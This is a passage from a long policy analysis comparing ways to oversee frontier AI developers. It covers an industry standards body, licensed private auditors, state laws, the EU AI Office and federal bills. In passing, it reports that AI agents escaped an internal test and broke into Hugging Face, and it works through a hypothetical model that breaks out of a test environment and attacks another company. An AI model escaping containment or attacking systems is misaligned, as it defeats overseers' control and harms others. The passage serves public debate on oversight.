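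| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment without a pass | Unclear |

### What would happen to a company that refused?

If the Authority judged a model unsafe and the developer released it anyway, the obvious penalty would be expulsion. An expelled broker loses its business, but an expelled AI company could keep selling the model. The Authority could publicise its objections and hope that customers cared. Banks or insurers could give it more influence by insisting on certified models, as the nuclear operators' insurer insists on INPO membership. Without such requirements, the Authority would depend mostly on its members' goodwill.

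A developer could also stay out. Meta is not among the three companies planning the Authority, and Zuckerberg has argued against even a month's delay. Meta did sign the White House Accord, but by late November neither Meta nor Google had signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Companies that sign the call promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. If Meta also stayed outside the Authority, a member that delayed a model could lose customers to Meta, which is the problem a joint body is supposed to solve.

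Altman's argument for going ahead is still reasonable. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and a common test or incident form would give a future regulator something to build on. Not all the founders have given up on legislation. In November Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But if the joint body is weak, its existence could become a reason to delay creating a stronger one.

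Industry funding could also weaken the Authority's judgements. Council on Foreign Relations analysts compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public representatives a majority on its board. The analysts warn that this protection can weaken as those representatives acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

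### Would the rules shut out smaller developers?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits that position.

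David Sacks's complaint about the cost of compliance also applies to a joint body. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the companies' safety campaign, extends the argument by pointing out that the White House Accord calls for internal teams and board committees that the signatories already have. If Congress later made these measures law, the signatories would comply from the first day, while developers of open models would have to set up the teams and committees from scratch.

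Companies have used standards bodies to hurt competitors. In the 1970s an official of a company that made safety devices for boilers also helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and his colleagues used the committee to issue a letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and the company's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. Three AI companies running a joint body would face the same temptation whenever a rival's cheaper model came up for review.

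Hassabis's proposal would partly address this concern by exempting start-ups and universities unless their models reached the frontier thresholds, and by giving open-source developers seats on the board. Similarly, the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts.

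These exemptions protect most small companies, but the thresholds are hard to set. If the body raises them as the best models improve, a model that counted as frontier class one year could be exempt the next, although it would be no less dangerous. Keeping them fixed would bring in more small developers every year. Open models are especially hard to fit in because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall downloaded copies. A strict test might therefore fail many open models for good reasons, but companies that sell closed models would still profit.

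### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Shared testing standards are usually acceptable, because they help customers compare products. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it resembles a cartel holding back supply. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices said that such an argument should be made to Congress.

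That is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) met the request with suspicion. He has described the companies' whole safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors through compliance costs, according to AI Central, and his agency is investigating how the companies disclosed and contained incidents involving their AI agents. His suspicion is reasonable, because a waiver that permitted any joint delay could also permit delays meant to protect profits. A narrower waiver might allow only delays tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and a published explanation.

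Even if the FTC promised not to sue, a state or a competitor such as Cohere still could. Only Congress could reliably prevent such lawsuits. A 2004 law already reduces the damages that a standards body may owe if the body is open and balanced and allows appeals, but the law does not protect the companies that take part.

FINRA has a better defence against antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. Courts have sometimes exempted the securities industry's own rules from antitrust law when the SEC had the power to review them. But in 1963 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone links to a Texas dealer without telling him why. The planned Authority has given up on federal oversight, and with it the best argument for a similar exemption. It can probably write tests without an exemption, but organising the kind of slowdown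 Hassabis and Amodei have in mind would be legally dangerous.

### Who decides what counts as safe?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to self-regulation on broader grounds. He argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest, and that self-regulation is not enough to ensure this. FINRA's legal position supports his argument. Congress wrote into law that the rules of a brokers' association such as FINRA must protect investors and the public interest, and the SEC can reject a rule that does not. By contrast, the founders of the Standards Authority would choose its purpose themselves.

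The companies would probably choose to test for a narrow set of risks. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that people will not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. Covering all of these would be a lot to ask of one organisation. Specialists in cyberattacks have no particular insight into unemployment, and other public bodies can deal with privacy. But even within cybersecurity, somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable, and the companies that profit from a release should not decide that for everyone else.

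The analysts would therefore split the work. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could fund shared testing equipment for any evaluator to use, perhaps through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, but would have no financial influence over the standards. Evaluation would be separate from both standard-setting and the provision of equipment. The Standards Authority would do nearly the reverse, since its founders want it to write the standards and have yet to decide whether it will test anything.

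## Could licensed private auditors do the inspecting?

The companies behind the Standards Authority want it to certify the outside auditors who examine them. Under a different model, private auditors would still do most of the technical work, but government officials would certify them and could bar them from the field.

### How a regulatory market would work

The theory comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves in the public interest. They proposed that developers buy regulation from private firms licensed by the government.

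The government sets a target, such as a maximum number of deaths per million miles for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it. One might inspect the cars' software, while another might monitor every vehicle on the road. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator and follow its requirements, but can choose which one. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that let standards slip.

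Competition is supposed to reward the regulator that finds a cheaper or less intrusive way to get the same result. The state also needs fewer specialists, because it supervises a handful of regulators instead of every model. The danger is that developers will prefer whichever regulator asks least of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. That could work for cars, because officials can count deaths. It is much harder to apply to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a careless regulator could have as clean a record as a strict one until the first disaster.

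### What California and Illinois have enacted

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, provides for licensed auditors, as this model does, but does not require developers to use them. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organisations. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor over problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

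Under the law's text, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), companies can develop or operate a model in California without hiring an assessor, and a bad result carries no penalty. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. In the first, a certificate would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Legislators eventually removed that too. The original defence was bad for the public, since a victim might have lost in court because a paid assessor had missed a fault. But without such protection, a developer that expects a bad result has little reason to ask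 for an assessment.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires people and organisations that conduct AI audits to register with the state and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The audits examine a company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to comply with state law. AB 1405 therefore mainly regulates the auditors and does not specify what happens to a developer that does badly in an audit.

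California has twice come close to requiring audits. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's current frontier AI law, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

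Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This could create business for the assessors that California designates, if Illinois accepts them. But a yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because a developer may release several models between audits.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

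By September 2026 Newsom had become more interested in compulsory checks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed nine days after SB 813 became law, brought forward the deadline for the assessors' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. It also directed officials to consult national experts on whether to change the law to make developers host assessors in their laboratories, have their safety reports independently verified, build a "kill switch" for frontier models, or report more kinds of incident.

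The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is 85 pages long. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. One was Hadfield, and the report adopts much of her model. The others were Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Newsom released the report in Washington on 18 November and offered it as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

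The experts' central recommendation is to make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed assessors would turn the state's standards into test procedures. They would have enough access to the models to keep assessing them, and would give officials their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu news agency report.

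The state could revoke the licence of an assessor that lost its independence or expertise. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts also want California to consider having officials assign assessors to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own. Companies would still pay the assessors' fees, plus a surcharge to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

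Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the definition of an incident would expand to include loss of control over a model. Legal protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees. The wider definition is probably more important than the shorter deadline. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack soon after tracing it to its own agents, but if earlier escapes had counted as incidents, officials could have learned of them weeks before the attack.

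The report also recommends giving the state power to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with less and less human involvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Officials would need those figures to set a sensible cap, but they would also have to distinguish a model that designs its successor from one that helps an engineer fix a bug.

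Developers of large models would have to show that they could shut the models down in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a dangerous model, state officials could order an immediate shutdown, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate what had gone wrong.

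None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic welcomed the report's discussion of independent evaluation without endorsing the whole plan. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Some of the report's co-authors argue that having assessors trained to look for catastrophic risks would make it easier to test later for discrimination and other harms. The licensing system may be reusable in that way, but the assessors' expertise would be less so, since a biosecurity specialist is not trained to judge whether a hiring program treats women unfairly.

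### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

SB 813 allows an assessor to accept payment from the company it assesses, at normal market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out an open bribe but does not remove the assessor's fear of losing next year's contract.

Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Even without a threat, an evaluator that wants to be invited back may describe a doubtful result more gently or not insist on seeing an awkward document.

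Company staff may also worry about being too open with evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent assessors. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Licensing assessors would not remove that fear, which is a reason to take the experts' proposals on whistleblowers seriously.

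The best evidence on what happens when the inspected company chooses its inspector comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

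The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, randomly assigned an auditor to each, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then did back-checks, returning to some of these plants without warning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

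Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney. The back-checks showed that the true figure was 59 per cent. Many auditors had simply written down numbers just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people.

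Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the large differences between plants, but the worst polluters made the biggest cuts. They had good reason to, because the state regulator could already close plants that were far over the limit, and honest audits gave it better information about which plants those were.

The experiment strongly supports the experts' suggestion that officials assign assessors. But Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not tell how much each contributed. If California assigned assessors without also checking their work and protecting their pay, it would copy only part of what the experiment tested.

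Back-checks would be harder to do for AI. A second engineer can hold a probe in the same chimney, but a second evaluator needs access to the same version of the model, a lot of computing power and perhaps weeks of work. Random assignment would also achieve less if only a few organisations were qualified, because the same evaluator would soon be assigned to the same company again, though it would still not depend on that company for its next job. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. A small field also makes it easier for critics to claim that the assessors all think alike. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have already been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

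### The supervisor that followed Enron

Another answer is to let companies keep paying their auditors but have a public body inspect the auditors' work. The United States adopted this system for accountancy after the energy company Enron, which had hidden huge debts from its investors, went bankrupt in December 2001.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's practices, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents as federal scrutiny of the company grew, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

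Before 2002, accountants relied heavily on peer review, in which one firm checks another's work. Deloitte gave its competitor Andersen, Enron's auditor, a passing review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. Firms must register with the Board before auditing companies whose shares trade in the United States. Its funding comes mainly from a fee on listed companies, so it does not have to please the auditors it inspects.

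The same law addressed the conflict of interest more directly. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and moved the choice of auditor from executives to independent directors, though the audited company still pays the auditor.

The Board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose audits to review, many because they look risky, and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The Board publishes the failures it finds and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm deals with them within a year.

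In 2023, more than two decades after Enron, inspectors found that 46 per cent of the audits they examined lacked sufficient evidence. The figure fell to 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, it fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These figures do not mean that the companies' accounts were false, and they probably exaggerate the problem because inspectors look for difficult cases. But even a one-in-five failure rate is high for firms that know their work may be inspected.

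Staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Board planned to inspect and used them to improve their paperwork in advance. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI supervisor would need to keep its choice of back-checks secret so that auditors couldn't prepare for them in the same way.

SB 813 has no equivalent of the Board's inspections. It requires assessors to send the state an annual report summarising their methods and any changes in their funding, but it does not require officials to recheck individual assessments. A careless assessor could therefore report good methods every year but apply them badly. The experts' plan would help by giving officials the unredacted findings, but someone would still have to check a sample of them against the models.

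### What could an AI audit certify?

Financial auditors at least have detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, while AI assessors have few agreed technical standards. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for this reason. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings.

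Evaluators are cautious about how much their tests prove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test setting. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel added that evaluations get less accurate as they expand from a single model to many agents working together. Supervisors most need to understand this kind of system, because many such agents carried out the Hugging Face attack.

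An auditor can already check many facts about a developer, including whether it ran the safety tests it promised, whether the test environment was cut off from the internet, who could copy the model's weights, and what staff did when an alarm went off. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that this kind of work depends on records made at the time, because oversight otherwise begins too late. For example, an auditor who arrives a year after an incident cannot examine logs that nobody kept.

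Judging whether a model is safe enough to release is much harder. An assessor can report that a model failed to produce a working cyberattack in 500 attempts, but another team might succeed with a better prompt or more computing time. A certificate that simply declared the model "safe" would hide this uncertainty, so it would be more honest to list the tests, the results and the conditions under which they apply.

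Companies may also set themselves easy targets. SB 53 lets developers design and publish their own risk management, while public bodies check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence without fixing bad rules in place too soon. This is reasonable while the science of evaluation is young. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own promises will rate a developer that promises little and delivers it above one that promises a lot and narrowly misses. State standards would correct this if officials can write standards worth testing against. Waiting for perfect ones would be a mistake, because minimum rules on record-keeping, security and incident response can be written before that science matures.

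### When the auditor finds a problem

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who formerly led responsible AI strategy at Meta, points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would embed outside evaluators in frontier laboratories, according to the same article, but a company that welcomes evaluators can still ignore their findings.

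Findings matter only if the law attaches mandatory remedies to them. For a minor fault, the developer might have 30 days to fix it before a second test. For a serious one, the developer might have to stop using the model internally until an assessor had confirmed the repair. The developer would need a way to appeal, because assessors make mistakes and a wrong finding could cost it months of revenue.

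A private assessor is badly placed to impose such remedies alone. It could refuse to issue a certificate, but that would stop a developer only if the law made the certificate a condition of training or releasing a model. Such a law would also give a great deal of power to a small nonprofit that might be relying on the developer's next payment, so a public official should issue the final order.

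## What would a public regulator created by law look like?

The European Union's AI Office, set up in 2024, can order a company to withdraw an AI model. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so its decisions are formally the Commission's. The Office supervises any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

### The EU AI Office

Under the AI Act, these companies must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how their models work. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

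These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents and other information. If that information is not enough, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a danger, the Office can test the model or appoint experts to do so. The developer must provide access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a company that refuses.

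A company doesn't need the Office's approval to release a model. This avoids a queue, but the Office will often be dealing with a model that people already use. Withdrawing an open model would also do little about copies that people had already downloaded. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

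The Office has a longer record of writing rules than of enforcing them. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can meet their duties. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to give the Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models by about the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

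The Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, and the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, a similar law, suggests that results may take much longer. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later, a period in which frontier developers release several models.

### New York's oversight office

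New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a smaller supervisor. It will be an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large frontier developers will have to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The office will assess the developers and publish an annual report, but it cannot block a model's release. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

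Congress could make the office largely redundant before it has done much work, because the main federal bill would override the frontier AI laws of New York, California and Illinois.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

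A developer's duties would grow with its size. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it was released, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in the previous three years would have to publish a safety plan and be audited every year. It would normally also have to report every three months on catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. If it had spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion, it would also have to hire a licensed assessor with continuing access to its records, staff and systems. The assessor would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least twice a year.

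Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The bill's thresholds are consistent with that description, but the Under Secretary could raise them and not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

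The assessor would have to judge whether, given a company's precautions, the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. This is an odd job for a technical inspector, because an engineer can estimate how often a model gets past its safeguards but has no special knowledge of how many lives its medical discoveries might save. A developer could also defend a very large risk by forecasting even larger benefits.

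The Secretary of Commerce, not the assessor or the Under Secretary, could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold for a catastrophe is almost the same as in California law. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to be imminent, not the disaster itself. A Secretary could then act against a model that had just broken out of its test environment, without waiting to see whether it attacked a target such as a hospital. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

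The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, and could renew the final order after making a new finding. This would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer improvise with export controls for that purpose, as the administration did against Anthropic's models in June.

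In return for federal oversight, states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of this clause.

### Government testing with a deadline

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government staff to test the models. He argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

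Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, access to a model before its first release and after any substantial change. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models.

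The bill would reverse current policy. The voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026 last up to 30 days, and his order ruled out using them to require licences. Gottheimer responded that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same day as Gottheimer's statement, also proposes compulsory tests with a deadline. Congress would make CAISI a permanent institution and give it more money, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would decide how to respond, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its decision.

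OpenAI's plan covers some of what happens before release. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement. But the plan's proposed duty to report incidents concerns "deployed models", so it would not clearly have covered the internal test from which agents broke into Hugging Face the following month.

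The deadline in both plans protects developers from a slow agency. But it also means the review can only be as thorough as the agency's staffing allows, an objection that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised against OpenAI's blueprint. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving the agency short of reviewers. If models instead had to wait until the review was finished, the same administration could hold up the whole industry. As a compromise, the law could let the agency ask a court for more time if it could point to a specific unresolved danger.

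The Institute also warns Congress against overriding state laws before the federal system works. Congress could override them quickly, but developing reliable tests and training assessors could take years. In the meantime, developers might face neither state laws nor a working federal system. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal regulator has shown it can do the job.

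### Permission to build

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would go much further. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge UN* (2026). Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and the department would have to approve each advanced model before release. Regulators would have full access to the companies' systems, staff and facilities. The bill would halt development of the most powerful systems until the department had hired its staff and written its safety rules.

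The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The first part of that definition could cover models that people already use. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but a regulator applying the summary's wording might have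 to do that. To keep the promise, the ban's sponsors need to write a narrower test.

Amodei rejects a pause in his outline of 30 November, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but his plan would make companies seek clearance earlier than most other plans would. Common Dreams (2026) reports that developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it and again before using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the companies.

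The outline also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A review before release doesn't cover this internal use. But the wait would help only if people used it to find and fix problems. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI considers the proposed periods too short and says AI progress could still accelerate dramatically.

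Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the company's own draft from October. That draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says he wants states to remain largely free to adopt stronger protections, and that winning support for his principles will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic can settle Bullock's doubt by endorsing a bill that contains those principles.

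### The proposals compared

| Law or proposal | What triggers coverage | Who decides | Before or after release | Internal deployment | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Offering a model in the EU; stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Mainly after | Mostly excluded | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger companies | Secretary of Commerce | Either | Covered | Only for imminent catastrophic risk |
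| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department regulations | NSA, through its recommendations | Before | Review tied to release | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Building advanced AI | New federal department | Before | Monitoring at every stage | Yes |
| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable models | Developer, after CAISI's tests | Before | Periodic private assessments | No |
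| Amodei outline | Advanced models | Government, after independent tests | Before | Covered | Yes |

### One model under three laws

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and similar spending on AI, starts training a model on 1 March 2028. It plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations and to release the model in the United States and Europe on 1 September. Its engineers start using the finished model internally on 10 June. On 20 June the model breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company, and the developer finds out on 25 June. Assume that EU law has not changed and that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act as introduced.

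In Europe, the developer would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, since it would know from the start that the model would pass 10²⁵ operations. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, by 30 June. The AI Office could ask questions at either point. But the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model concerns its availability on the market, so the Commission could not clearly stop this one before 1 September.

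Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have a licensed assessor throughout, and the Secretary of Commerce could intervene even during training if the evidence was strong enough. The developer would have to report the breakout by 28 June. If the assessor concluded on 30 June that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary by 3 July. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 5 July, the developer would have to stop using the model at once, and the order could last until 19 August. The developer could request a hearing by 15 July, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days. A final order issued on 14 August would keep the model off the market until 12 November, unless the Secretary renewed or lifted it or a court set it aside. Without such an order, the developer could release the model on 1 September without seeking approval.

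The American AI Security Act would have no effect in March or June. To be sure of releasing the model on time, the developer would have to give the NSA access by 3 July. The NSA's first 30 days would end on 2 August, and an extension would end on 1 September. If the NSA recommended stronger safeguards by then, the developer would generally have to put them in place before release. If the NSA had not finished by 1 September, the developer could release the model that day.

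Now suppose the developer cancelled the release and kept the model for its own research. The NSA would have no release to review, and the Commission would have nothing to withdraw. Of the three laws, only the FRONTIER Act would still give the government a clear way to stop the developer's engineers from using the model.

### The debate in Britain

Britain has tested frontier models through its AI Security Institute for longer than most countries, but it has no equivalent of the AI Office. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A government update on AI in September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

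A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The government's established approach is to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office handles personal data, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority handles financial firms. This works reasonably well when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, but it leaves no regulator legally responsible for a developer whose model escapes during a test.

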